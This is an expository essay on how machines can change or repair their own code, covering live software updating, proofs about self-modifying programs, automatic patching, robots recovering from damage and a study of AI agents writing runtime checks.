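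A machine that receives no input and uses no randomness does only what its initial program and data determine, however often it rewrites itself. If it does receive input, the initial program and data still determine what it will do for each possible series of inputs. If input counts as taking a machine beyond its initial program, then an ordinary thermostat goes beyond its program too, because the program alone does not determine whether the heating will be on tonight.

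Turing used this reasoning in a letter to Ashby, probably written in 1946. Ashby planned to build a special machine that would try out variations in its behaviour and keep the successful ones. Turing suggested using the ACE instead. He wrote that a brain may change its own circuits, but the ACE could model such a brain while "the actual construction of the ACE did not alter". Only the stored data would change, and at worst the model would run slightly slower than a purpose-built machine. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes the machines Turing imagined in 1946 as able to change their structure by learning, as brains do. That is true of the modelled brain, but Turing states explicitly in the letter that the computer running the model stays the same.

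In 1950 Turing returned to the puzzle of how a machine's rules can change if they already describe how it will react to everything. He answered that learning changes only the more modest rules, which are valid only for a time. He drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change under it while it mostly stays the same.

Self-modification can still be useful, because an interpreter takes extra steps for every instruction and a program that edits itself directly may run much faster. A fixed interpreter also does not make a bad change safe, so "this machine never changes its own code" is a weak assurance unless one also knows what the machine stores as data, which for an agent includes its saved notes.

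### Four responses to an unforeseen input

Suppose a program reads invoices and expects dates in the form 2026-12-05. Then an invoice arrives from a new supplier with the date "5 décembre 2026", a format nobody had planned for. The program could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the program does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops with an error | Every other invoice has to wait |
| Safe state | Sets the invoice aside for a clerk | The clerk cannot keep up |
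| General rule or trained network, unchanged | Passes the date to a language model, which reads the French | The model guesses wrongly and nobody notices |
| Rewrite | Writes and saves a new routine for French dates | The routine misreads dates that the program used to read correctly |

Only the rewrite is self-modification. A crash is usually the worst of the other three, though it makes the problem visible. Turing warned Ashby that a computer in ordinary, disciplined use would be "entirely uncritical when anything goes wrong". A program that misreads the date and keeps running can do more damage than one that stops.

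The language model is a counterexample to premise 5. Its makers did not foresee this invoice or write the model's weights by hand. Training set the weights before anyone used the model, so it goes beyond what people foresaw and wrote without having to change when the invoice arrives. However, a general rule can give an answer where it should not. If the next invoice has the date 05/12/2026, the model may choose 5 December when the supplier meant 12 May. A rewritten routine could make the same mistake, and would then repeat it on every later invoice.

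The three responses that leave the program alone can all be inadequate. Stopping may be dangerous or too expensive. The existing rules may give wrong answers. Even a correct response may be too slow or expensive to work out afresh each time, for example if ten thousand French invoices arrive every day. The program then has to change, but a programmer can usually change it. The case for letting the machine do it is strong only when people cannot act in time, as with a spacecraft whose signals take hours to reach Earth, or when there are more problems than people can handle.

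The machine also needs a way to find out which change is right. The text 05/12/2026 doesn't show which number is the month, so the program can't work it out by rewriting its code. It needs information from outside the code, which it could get by looking for an earlier invoice from the same supplier dated 25/12 or by asking somebody.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had planned for traffic lights without power. Its cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's own *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more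 than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for confirmation before it crossed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many arrived together that a backlog built up. Queues of this kind can appear quite suddenly. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and nine arrive, they keep up. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait 12 minutes. (These numbers are only an illustration, as Waymo's account does not give the real ones.)

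Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights, but acknowledged that slow responses to its cars had contributed in some cases. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require one particular car to move first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

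Waiting for an answer is a reasonable safe state for one car on a quiet street, but when many cars wait at busy junctions during an emergency, they block roads that fire engines may need. The company eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over, park and return to their depots in waves. After the event, people at the company began to change the software across the fleet so that cars would have information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions more decisively.

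The cars probably would not have done better by rewriting themselves on the day. The obvious edit was to remove the request for confirmation, so a car would have deleted one of its own safety checks because the check was slow. A simpler remedy would have been a fixed rule, written in advance, that a car pulls over to the kerb, where it can do so safely, if no answer comes within a minute or two. Programmers could have written that rule without foreseeing a power cut, because they needed to anticipate only that an answer might be late.

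Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on autonomous vehicles, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a wrong response to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could damage roads and mobile networks as well as the power supply, and a car might then receive neither the answer it was waiting for nor the new information about power cuts.

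## How can code be replaced while the program is running?

Dynamic software updating replaces a program's code while the program keeps running. The usual method is to stop the program, install the new version and start it again. Nobody can use the program while it is stopped, and it loses whatever it held in memory, such as open connections. If a machine reprograms itself this way and the new version fails to start, the machine is no longer running and cannot fix it. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) reports that engineers first developed dynamic updating for a few fields, such as telephone networks and financial transactions, and that it later spread to web services with users at every hour.

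### The steps of a live update

Suppose a login program counts each user's failed attempts and locks the account at five. The counter never goes down, so a user who mistypes a password once a month eventually gets locked out. A new version stores the times of the failed attempts in a list and locks the account only after five failures within an hour.

```
Old record:  alice   3
New record:  alice   [09:14, 09:15, 09:31]
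```

The program can change over in five steps:

1. Load the new code into memory beside the old code, which carries on working.
2. Wait for a moment when nothing is in the middle of the old code.
3. Convert the data that the old code left behind, so that each counter becomes a list.
4. Redirect calls, so that the next login attempt runs the new code.
5. Keep the old code, and a way to turn lists back into counters, in case the new version fails.

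There are several ways to find the right moment to update. Programmers can mark suitable points in advance, such as the end of each request. Jvolve, one of the systems compared in *Dynamic Software Updating in Java* (2025), leaves a marker in the program's record of unfinished functions and applies the update when the marked function returns.

The conversion is the hardest step in this example because Alice's counter does not contain the times that the list needs. If the converter fills the list with three copies of the current time, a customer who mistyped a password last month will be locked out after two more mistakes. If it creates an empty list, somebody guessing passwords gets five more attempts. The right choice depends on whether the owner worries more about annoyed customers or about intruders, which a programmer cannot tell from either version of the code. Some Java systems generate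 the conversion automatically or copy the old values across. This works well when the format barely changes, but no tool can recover times that the old version never recorded.

### What can go wrong during the switch

An update can arrive in the middle of an operation. Suppose the old code has read Alice's counter, 3, and is about to write back 4 when the update turns the counter into a list. The old code then writes 4 over the list. At Alice's next failed login, the new code tries to add a time to the number 4 and crashes. The same kind of fault occurred in the Amazon outage, when the Enactor acted on an outdated check. Testing each version separately cannot reveal this fault, because the program ends up in a state that neither version would reach alone.

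Bad conversions can be harder to notice. A careless converter might put the old counter, 3, into a list, which gives [3]. The new code then treats 3 as the time of a failed login. Many computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so this login appears to be more than fifty years old and the program ignores it. An intruder gets five more attempts, and nothing reports an error.

Old and new code can also run side by side. If two servers share the login records and only one has the new version, the other will look for a number and find a list. Messages cause the same problem. Learn You Some Erlang's *Leveling Up in The Process Quest* gives the example of a programmer who updates a process in a live system to expect a different kind of input, which leads to many error reports.

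### Why no test can approve every valid update

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, gave a general definition of a valid live update and proved that validity is undecidable, so no procedure can correctly judge every update. Hayden and colleagues explain that, under this definition, an update is valid if the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. For example, a login record may contain a list of plausible times but not the number 4.

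The obstacle is again the halting problem. Suppose an update arrives while the old version is running a long calculation, and the program can switch to the new version only when that calculation ends. The update is then valid if and only if the calculation halts.

Gupta and colleagues also found conditions that guarantee an update is valid in programs made of procedures that call one another. A checker that relies on these conditions may reject a harmless update, just as eBPF's checker may reject a harmless program. Working systems also block some harmless updates, because they allow updates only at certain points, replace a function only while nothing is using it, or refuse to change the format of existing data. In the example, waiting for the long calculation to finish would remove the difficulty, but the calculation might never finish.

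Hayden and colleagues doubt that one definition of a valid update can suit all updates. Their example is a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from a single computer. Users would expect open connections to survive the update. But if one computer has more connections than the limit and never closes them, the server never reaches a state that the new version could have reached, so the update counts as invalid. An update that cuts off every user counts as valid, even though it is no better than restarting the server.

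Hayden and colleagues propose that programmers write down what users should be able to rely on, for example that an account locked before the update is still locked afterwards. A tool then merges the old version, the new version and the conversion code into a single program that can switch versions at any permitted point, and ordinary checking software examines the result. The researchers tried this on two small programs of their own and on six releases of Redis, a widely used database. The checks took about four times as long as for a single version. They found errors that the researchers had planted in the conversion code, and some made by accident. The method covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and it can't find problems in behaviour that nobody wrote down.

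### Erlang

Erlang is a programming language with live updating built in. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that send each other messages, and each process handles one message at a time. *whatsapp architecture* (2025), an account of the messaging service's software, explains that this makes updating fairly easy because a process can finish its current message, convert its data and handle the next message with the new code.

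Erlang keeps up to two versions of each module (a file of related functions), and both can run at once. As Erlang/OTP's *Erlang Reference Manual* explains, a process moves to the current version only when it makes a call that includes the module's name. When someone loads a third version, Erlang deletes the oldest one and ends every process still running it.

If the data format changes, the procedure is stricter. The system suspends the affected processes, has each convert its data, and resumes them with the new code. Erlang/OTP's *Appup Cookbook* illustrates this with a process that stores a list of free channels and now also needs a count of all requests so far. Here too, the conversion has to supply a number that the old code did not record.

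Erlang/OTP's *Release Handling* explains that if an installation fails, the system restarts with the old version. Even after a successful installation, any restart brings back the previous version until somebody marks the new one as permanent. The document does not claim that this process prevents old and new code from running together. Processes outside the update keep running during it, and a process that starts at the wrong moment can run old code. When modules depend on each other in a circle, there may be no safe order in which to replace them. The document therefore recommends small changes that stay compatible with the previous version. For the login page, this could mean an intermediate version that accepts both counters and lists.

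The updating mechanism is software too, and it has had faults. A module can include a function that runs when the module loads. Before release 19, if that function failed, the system retired the working version anyway and was left with no usable version of the module. Some parts also cannot be replaced while they are running. The machine has to restart the runtime system, on which all Erlang programs run, to install a new version of it.

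Many programmers who could update a running program prefer to restart it. WhatsApp loaded new code into running servers until several years after its acquisition, then switched to restarting them to deploy updates, like most other companies. Zenon (2024), in *HotCI*, attributes the feature's limited use to how hard it seems to understand, implement and test. A company with many servers can restart a few at a time while the others handle the traffic, so it gains less from live updating than someone with a single machine that must not stop.

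### Ksplice and the Linux security patches

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a new version normally requires a restart of the whole computer. Administrators often put this off, even for security fixes. Ksplice applies such fixes to a running Linux kernel. Arnold and Kaashoek, in *Ksplice*, describe a procedure with more checking in it than replacing:

1. Ksplice builds the kernel twice, with and without the fix, and compares the results to see which functions changed.
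2. It compares the affected parts of the running kernel with the build that lacks the fix, and gives up if it finds an unexpected difference.
3. It stops all the processors for about 0.7 milliseconds and checks that no task is inside a function it wants to replace, or due to return to one. If a task is, Ksplice tries again a little later, and after several failures it abandons the update.
4. It writes an instruction at the start of each old function that jumps to the new one. To undo the update, it removes these jumps.

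The comparisons use compiled code because a compiler often copies a short function into the functions that call it. An update that missed a copy could corrupt data. Of the 64 fixes in Arnold and Kaashoek's evaluation, 20 changed a function that the compiler had copied, although programmers had requested the copying in the source code in only 4 cases.

Those 64 fixes were all the significant ones for standard 32-bit PCs from May 2005 to May 2008, excluding fixes for flaws that could only make a computer unavailable. Ksplice applied 56 of them, or 88%, without any extra code. The other eight changed the meaning of data already in memory, as the new login page does, and a programmer had to write about 17 lines of code for each. The kernels kept working under a stress test, and the four attack programs the researchers could find no longer worked.

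This is good evidence, but security fixes are an easy kind of change. Programmers keep them small, and 35 of the 64 altered five lines or fewer. A person also had to check whether each fix changed the meaning of any data. Ksplice could not automatically replace a function that is always in use, such as the scheduler, which decides what the processor does next.

Supporting larger changes tends to slow programs down. Ginseng can take a running C program through several years of new releases, but it slows programs by 32% to 129%, according to Bazzi, Topp and Neamtiu in *How to Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*. They argue that any general method has to slow a program somewhat. Compilers make programs faster by reordering steps and dropping unneeded values, but wherever an update may happen, every value the new version might need has to exist and be up to date. Kitsune, another system for C, slows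 programs by only about 2%, partly because programmers mark some of the data to keep and write code that leads the new version back to the right place.

### Proofs about programs that overwrite themselves

Overwriting instructions makes it harder to prove things about a program. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) gives an example of a program that changes one byte of its own code. The change turns an instruction that stores the number 9 into one that jumps to address 9, where the program copies a file. Anyone who analyses only the original code will conclude that the program never copies the file. Malware writers use this trick to hide their programs from virus scanners.

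In *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), Cai, Shao and Vaynberg showed that such programs can still have proofs of correctness. They treated instructions as ordinary data, so that a statement about the program can also describe what its code looks like at each stage. The three-line program that adds up a table by raising its own first instruction is a simple case. Let *a*ᵢ be the number in cell *i*. The statement to prove is that after *k* passes

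- cell 1 contains 5100 + *k*, and
- the total is *a*₁₀₀ + *a*₁₀₁ + … + *a*₉₉₊ₖ.

At the start *k* is 0, the total is 0 and the statement is true. Suppose it is true after *k* passes, with *k* below 900. Cell 1 then contains a number between 5100 and 5999, which is the instruction to add the number in cell 100 + *k*. The next pass adds that number and raises the instruction by one, so the statement is also true after *k* + 1 passes. After 900 passes cell 1 contains 6000, which is outside that range, so the proof does not cover the next pass, where the program goes wrong.

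The proof also relies on the program writing only to cell 1. Cai and colleagues handled such facts with separation logic, a way of reasoning about parts of memory that do not overlap. A computer checked their proofs for a series of small programs, some of which generate new code as they run. Touili and Ye point out that a person has to supply the central statement for each program. The proofs also show only that a program gives the right result if it finishes, and they ignore that a processor may keep a copy of recent instructions and run an old one after the program has overwritten it. Later work addressed both limits for a small just-in-time compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code while they run.

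Touili and Ye's method doesn't need a hand-written statement, but it requires a finite set of rules that the program can switch on and off. A program with *n* such rules can have up to 2ⁿ versions, so translating them all into a single program that never changes soon becomes impractical. Their method instead works directly on the changing program, and they applied it to 892 self-modifying malicious programs.

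Progress toward realistic updating systems has been slow. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a tool for computer-checked proofs about real machine code that changes its own instructions. It includes a full proof for a toy program, but only a sketch for a realistic program that patches running code. All these proofs also depend on knowing what forms the code can take. When a language model writes a new function, nobody knows those forms in advance, so the new code must be checked separately when it arrives.

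### Software that chooses its own components

Live updating largely solves the problem of keeping a program running while its code changes, at least for small changes at well-chosen moments. That is only one part of "without system failure", and live updating does little to ensure the quality of the new code. If a fix to the login page contained a mistake that locked out every customer, Ksplice's method would install it as smoothly as a correct one.

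People also write the new code in most of these systems, even when the aim is to recover from unforeseen problems. *DaiFu* (2025) uses live updating to rescue deep-learning programs that crash, for example because of unexpected input data. Developers can correct the program in place and resume it almost at once.

A research project using the programming language Dana gives software more choice between versions of its components. Dana programs consist of small components with fixed interfaces. A cache, for example, must be able to store an item and return it, but the system may have several caches that discard old items by different rules. All versions of a component should pass the same tests. A controlling program works out how the components can fit together and swaps them while the system is in use, sometimes tens of times in less than a second. Dana's rules make it difficult to write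 code that ends up in a mixed state during a swap.

The researchers used it to build a web server with 42 possible designs, which differed in whether and how they cached and compressed pages. The controlling program measured how fast each design handled requests and sorted the traffic by how well it suited caching and compression. It mostly used the design that had done best, but sometimes tried another. It estimated the speed of untried designs from similar ones. For the same traffic, it settled on different designs for large servers than for a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

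This is self-modification in the full sense, since no person starts or approves the individual swaps. It also responds to conditions that nobody predicted. But people wrote the components and decided that speed was the goal. If a new kind of request needs a function that none of the components has, none of the 42 designs will help. Users may also get slow service during the search, while the program tries out poor designs.

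The researchers have also let the system create new components. It records the calls that a component receives, makes random changes to copies of the component, and replays the calls to see which copy is fastest. It then adds that copy to the pool. So far they have applied this to components that are hard to break completely. One is the hash function, which decides where a table stores each item. If it always returns zero, every item lands in the same place and the table becomes very slow, but it still finds everything. By contrast, a random change to a sorting routine can easily make it run faster but sort incorrectly.

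## Can a machine notice and repair a failure that nobody foresaw?

Live updating lets a machine install a repair while it runs, but something still has to detect the failure and produce the repair. These are separate abilities. If a mistake in the login page locks out every customer, a program that counts successful logins can raise an alarm without identifying the cause. A programmer might be able to fix the mistake in five minutes, but won't start until somebody reports it. Engineers have been trying to automate both detection and repair for more than twenty years. In experiments from 2026, AI agents were much better at repairing failures than at writing code to detect them, at least until somebody told them what the detection was for.

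### IBM's autonomic computing

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed autonomic computing, which he named after the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought. That October, IBM warned in a manifesto that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) argues, in part, that as systems become more connected, designers are less able to anticipate how the parts will interact, so the systems have to deal with those interactions while they run.

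The design puts a manager program beside each component, such as a database. The manager repeats four steps and keeps what it knows about the component in a shared store:

1. Monitor: record how long the database takes to answer.
2. Analyse: compare the times with the target and look for a cause, such as a lack of memory.
3. Plan: choose a change, such as giving the database more memory.
4. Execute: make the change, then go back to monitoring.

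Kephart and Chess illustrate repair with an accounting system that installs five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system goes back to its old version. A diagnostic program then uses the log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to identify which of the three caused the errors. It sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the module.

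In this example the machine detects the failure, limits the damage and finds the cause, but a person writes the repair. The general plan was similar, in that the system would compare its diagnosis with a list of known patches and alert a programmer if none fitted. People would also have to write the tests that define wrong output and set the managers' goals. Kephart and Chess warned that such systems would "greatly magnify the consequences of any error" in those goals. They hoped the systems would use "deep-seated notions" of acceptable behaviour to reject dangerous or implausible goals, but somebody would have to specify those notions too.

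### ClearView and the Firefox attacks

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) presented ClearView, a system that generates patches, as a way to keep programs running through attacks. ClearView works on ordinary Windows programs without source code or human help, and it can add or remove a patch without restarting the program.

1. **Learn.** ClearView observes the program in normal use and infers rules that have always held at a particular instruction. A rule may be that a number is at least 1, that one number never exceeds another, or that a call always goes to one of a few known functions.
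2. **Detect.** One monitor looks for jumps to code that the program should not run. Another looks for writes outside the memory that the program has reserved. Either one stops the program.
3. **Locate.** ClearView adds checks on the learned rules near the place where the program failed. When the failure happens again, it looks for rules that the program broke just before failing and obeyed the rest of the time.
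4. **Generate.** For each such rule, it builds patches that force the program to obey. A patch might reset a number to an allowed value, skip a call or leave the current function early.
5. **Evaluate.** It installs a patch and lets the program run. A patch that lasts ten seconds without a failure or crash counts as a success for the time being. Its score is its successes minus its failures, plus a bonus if it has never failed, and ClearView uses the patch with the highest score.

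One of the bugs ClearView repaired made the Firefox browser calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The routine that copies memory treats negative numbers as large positive ones (−1 becomes 4,294,967,295), so it copied far too much data, which allowed an attacker to run their own code. ClearView had learned that this length was always at least 1. Its patch changed any smaller value to 1, and Firefox kept running.

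In February 2008 eleven engineers from an outside company tested ClearView for DARPA, the research agency of the US military. They had its source code and its developers' analysis of its weaknesses. They chose ten flaws in an old version of Firefox and wrote attacks that exploited them. ClearView blocked all the attacks, and for seven of the ten flaws it found a patch that let Firefox survive and display later pages correctly. Finding a patch took 4.9 minutes on average, compared with about 28 days for human developers to write and distribute a fix. Some candidate patches made Firefox crash, and ClearView discarded them. The engineers compared 57 ordinary web pages in the patched and unpatched browsers and found no differences. They also could not make ClearView produce a patch without an attack.

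ClearView did not patch three flaws because its preparation did not cover them. For the first, it looked for broken rules in too few functions and missed the relevant rule, which was in the function one level up. It could patch this flaw once its developers had changed the settings. For the second, the pages used for learning had not run the relevant code enough, and ClearView could patch the flaw once the developers had added pages. The third needed a rule about the sum of several lengths, but ClearView's rules could compare only two quantities, so more examples would not have helped.

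The attacks were new to ClearView, but its developers had anticipated a lot. They had it learn from twelve web pages chosen to exercise parts of Firefox with known weaknesses, and it learned rules only for those parts. They also chose the two kinds of failure its monitors would detect. Neither monitor would have reacted if Firefox had shown a customer the wrong price without a memory error.

A program that survives may still be incorrect. Setting a length to 1 keeps the program running but does not recover the real length. According to a later analysis, ClearView produced patches for nine of the ten flaws, including two it patched after the test, and at least four of the nine were correct. Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that this approach suits programs that can tolerate some variation in their results. It suits a compiler less well, because one wrong value can spoil everything that follows.

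ClearView also needs at least four attacks to repair a failure: one to find the location, two to test the rules and one to try a patch. This is acceptable for a browser, especially if many computers share the patches, since most of them then get protection before anyone attacks them, but it does not help a machine that cannot survive its first failure.

### Robots that recover from damage

Many failed attempts are risky for a damaged robot. The computer scientist Josh Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover trying hundreds of thousands of movements "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". In 2006 he, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that did most of its trials in simulation.

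The robot began with no model of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models of itself that might explain the result. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because that movement would best separate good models from bad ones. After 16 movements, it used the best model to find a way of walking in simulation, and then walked that way.

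The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its best model, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg had become shorter and found a new way to walk. In 30 experiments with the damaged leg, its estimate of the new length, which was actually 9.7 cm, was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with about 5 cm when it chose its movements at random. Working out the whole body from nothing was harder. The robot got the arrangement of its parts right in only 13 of 30 experiments, compared with 7 or 8 when it moved at random.

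The researchers did not tell the robot which leg would break, but they had decided in advance what kinds of damage its model could represent. After the damage, the robot could change the lengths of the limbs in its model but not their arrangement. Such a model could not have directly represented a jammed motor.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing it. The robot relied on a table of ways to walk, prepared before any damage occurred. The designers classified each gait by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. A program tried 40 million gaits in simulation over about two weeks and kept the fastest of each type it found. The finished table held about 13,000 gaits.

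When the robot senses that its performance has dropped, it tries the most promising gait, measures its real speed with a camera and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. Let *P*(*x*) be the simulated speed of gait *x*, and *k*(*x*, *y*) the similarity of gaits *x* and *y* on a scale from 0 to 1. After the robot has tried a single gait *y*, and ignoring measurement error, its prediction for any gait *x* becomes

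*P*(*x*) + *k*(*x*, *y*) · (measured speed of *y* − *P*(*y*))

Suppose the table predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait but the damaged robot manages only 0.10, an error of −0.20. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.12, so the robot learns to avoid it without trying it. A very different gait, with a similarity of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.27, drops only to 0.25 and becomes a good candidate. The robot also gives some preference to gaits whose predictions are uncertain. It stops searching when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the table.

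The researchers shortened one leg, cut its power, removed it, or removed two legs. A standard gait designed by hand moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but the damaged robot at only about 0.04. The damaged robot found gaits with typical speeds of 0.17 to 0.24. The median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials. The same method let a robotic arm with eight joints recover from 14 kinds of damage, always in under two minutes and usually in under 30 seconds.

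When Cully and colleagues ran a standard version of the search without the table, the robot found no gait that worked. The robot wrote no new code after the damage. It chose among existing gaits, much as the web server chooses among 42 designs. It had enough different responses, in Ashby's terms, to handle damage that nobody had listed, because for any given leg, some gaits hardly used it. However, people had to supply the simulator and the description of a gait, and decide that speed was what mattered.

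*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor called reset-free trial and error. It relies on the fact that some behaviours that work well on an intact complex robot still work when the robot is damaged. Like its predecessor, it computes its table of behaviours in advance.

### Runtime checks that miss most failures

A walking robot can measure its speed, so it has a direct sign that something is wrong. Software often has no such sign unless someone writes code to look for one. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether AI agents write that code well. The agents wrote programs that ran on their own, without calling a language model at each step. These programs are fast and easy to read, but the agent is no longer there to see a failure. Unlike agents that edit their own scaffold, the agents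 in these experiments did not change.

The tasks were two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), adding and removing servers as traffic changed, and compiling a daily report from simulated apps (AppWorld). The main agent, OpenAI's Codex, ran each program, studied the failures, revised the code and kept versions that scored better. The results were good. On the server task, for example, the programs met their targets in about 15 of every 16 hours, up from 0.7 before the revisions.

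Many of the programs also had runtime checks, which inspect a program while it runs and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. The agent's instructions were to write down what each of its rules relied on and add a check for it. In most tasks, a check raised an alarm if observations contradicted it at least three times in a run and more often than they confirmed it.

The researchers then froze the programs and changed their surroundings. For example, new servers took 15 minutes to start instead of three, or an app wrote dates with the day first, like the French supplier's invoices. Separate AI sessions that had never seen the programs wrote most of the changes, and the researchers tried to keep only those that left the task possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score, and counted the failure as missed if the program's checks raised an alarm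 in fewer than half of the runs.

Cao and colleagues compared the checks with two simple detectors. The outcome rule raised an alarm whenever a run had fewer than half the program's normal number of successes, such as rescued divers. The general monitor learned the normal ranges of many measurements from 20 ordinary runs, much as ClearView does, and raised an alarm when a run fell outside them.

| Task | Failures of Codex programs with checks | Missed by the programs' own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
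|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The percentages are less exact than they look, partly because the failures are concentrated in a few changes. In Seaquest, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures, counting those in programs without checks. With all the agents pooled, AppWorld is the only task with clear evidence that the miss rate is above half. Craftax, where the checks caught everything, had only eight failures. Still, the outcome rule, which can be written in one line, did far better than the checks in three tasks.

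A Seaquest program shows how a correct check can miss a complete failure. In the game, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. One check tested whether touching a diver increased the number of divers on board. The researchers then made divers swim away whenever the submarine came near. The submarine never touched another diver, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from an average of 3.6 per run to none, and no alarm sounded in any of the ten runs.

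The check covered one way a rescue could go wrong, while the outcome rule covers every cause that reduces the number of rescues. As with the six-legged robot's measure of speed, nobody has to list the causes, because somebody has already chosen a number that shows whether the job is getting done. If the number is a poor one, the rule fails. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, would have passed it every day until the owner went bankrupt. The rule also needs a result that the program can see. In AppWorld, a program could not tell whether its finished report was correct, so the researchers could not use the rule there.

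Reacting to anything unusual is a poor substitute because it causes too many false alarms. In the first three tasks, the general monitor also raised alarms in 52 to 69% of the cases where the surroundings had changed but the program still worked adequately. In Craftax, it raised alarms on 68% of the days when nothing had changed. When the researchers asked Codex for Seaquest monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of ordinary runs.

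### Repairs without a hint

The researchers next called the agent back after every failure, with or without an alarm, and did not tell it what had changed. It could run the program in the new conditions and revise it. Among failures without an alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. These totals include failures of programs that had no checks, and the Seaquest figure comes from a second set of changes. The repaired Seaquest programs reached 81% of their original performance, up from 5% before the repair.

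The success rate in Seaquest depends partly on which changes count. The researchers excluded one change because no program completed a rescue under it. They calculated that if that change had produced 40 failures that Codex could not repair, the share of all Seaquest failures that were both missed and repaired would fall from 64% to 47%.

For repairs in Seaquest, a bare alert worked about as well as a report of what the monitor had observed. This was probably because the agent could experiment for itself, as the six-legged robot did, and mostly needed a signal to start.

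Among the open models, whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3.8-27B repaired most failures in both the server task and AppWorld. Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B did well in AppWorld but rarely succeeded in the server task, so even a timely alarm would often not have helped them there.

### Telling the agent what an alarm is for

In Seaquest, the standard instructions had presented the checks as part of playing the game, without mentioning that the program would later run alone. For some new sessions, the researchers therefore added a paragraph explaining that conditions might change without notice, that nobody would be watching, and that only a failed check could call the agent back to repair the program. They also wrote that alarms in normal conditions would waste the agent's time.

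With this paragraph, the checks in new Codex programs missed 6% of failures in Seaquest instead of 69%. In AppWorld, where the standard instructions had already mentioned alarms and unattended use, the share of missed failures fell from 95% to 0%. Cao and colleagues had predicted in writing that the checks would still miss many failures, but they were wrong in both cases.

All 16 of the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, which none of the standard programs did. Without those checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures, so their other checks were no better than before. But they also raised false alarms in 10% of ordinary runs, up from 6%.

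AppWorld needed a different solution because the programs could not observe whether a report was right. Codex wrote checks that obtained the same information in two ways and compared the answers. For example, a program might request a filtered list from an app, then fetch the full list, filter it itself and compare the two. This can reveal a change in the app that nobody has described, though both answers could match and still be wrong.

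Much of the weakness therefore came from the instructions rather than from what Codex could do. The person who wrote the extra paragraph did not have to foresee fleeing divers or reversed dates, only that something might change and that nobody would be watching. But the paragraph did not work for every model. In AppWorld, the three open models' checks still missed 84% of failures for Qwen (94% without the paragraph), 87% for Mistral (51% without) and 100% for gemma (86% without). Mistral's 51% is misleadingly low because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day, even when nothing was wrong.

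### How much a late alarm costs

The researchers replayed recorded runs and repairs as ten-day periods to find out whether better detection or better repair would help more. In each period, the surroundings changed before day 4, and at most one repair session was allowed. A score of 1 means the program achieved as much as it would have without the change. The table covers programs with checks that failed after the change.

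| What called the agent | Seaquest | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing Codex with an imaginary perfect repairer, but keeping the programs' own checks, added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in the server task. Part of the Seaquest gap came from the limit of one session, which a false alarm before day 4 used up. If early false alarms had not used up the session, the programs' own checks would have reached 0.60, still well below the general monitor's 0.81.

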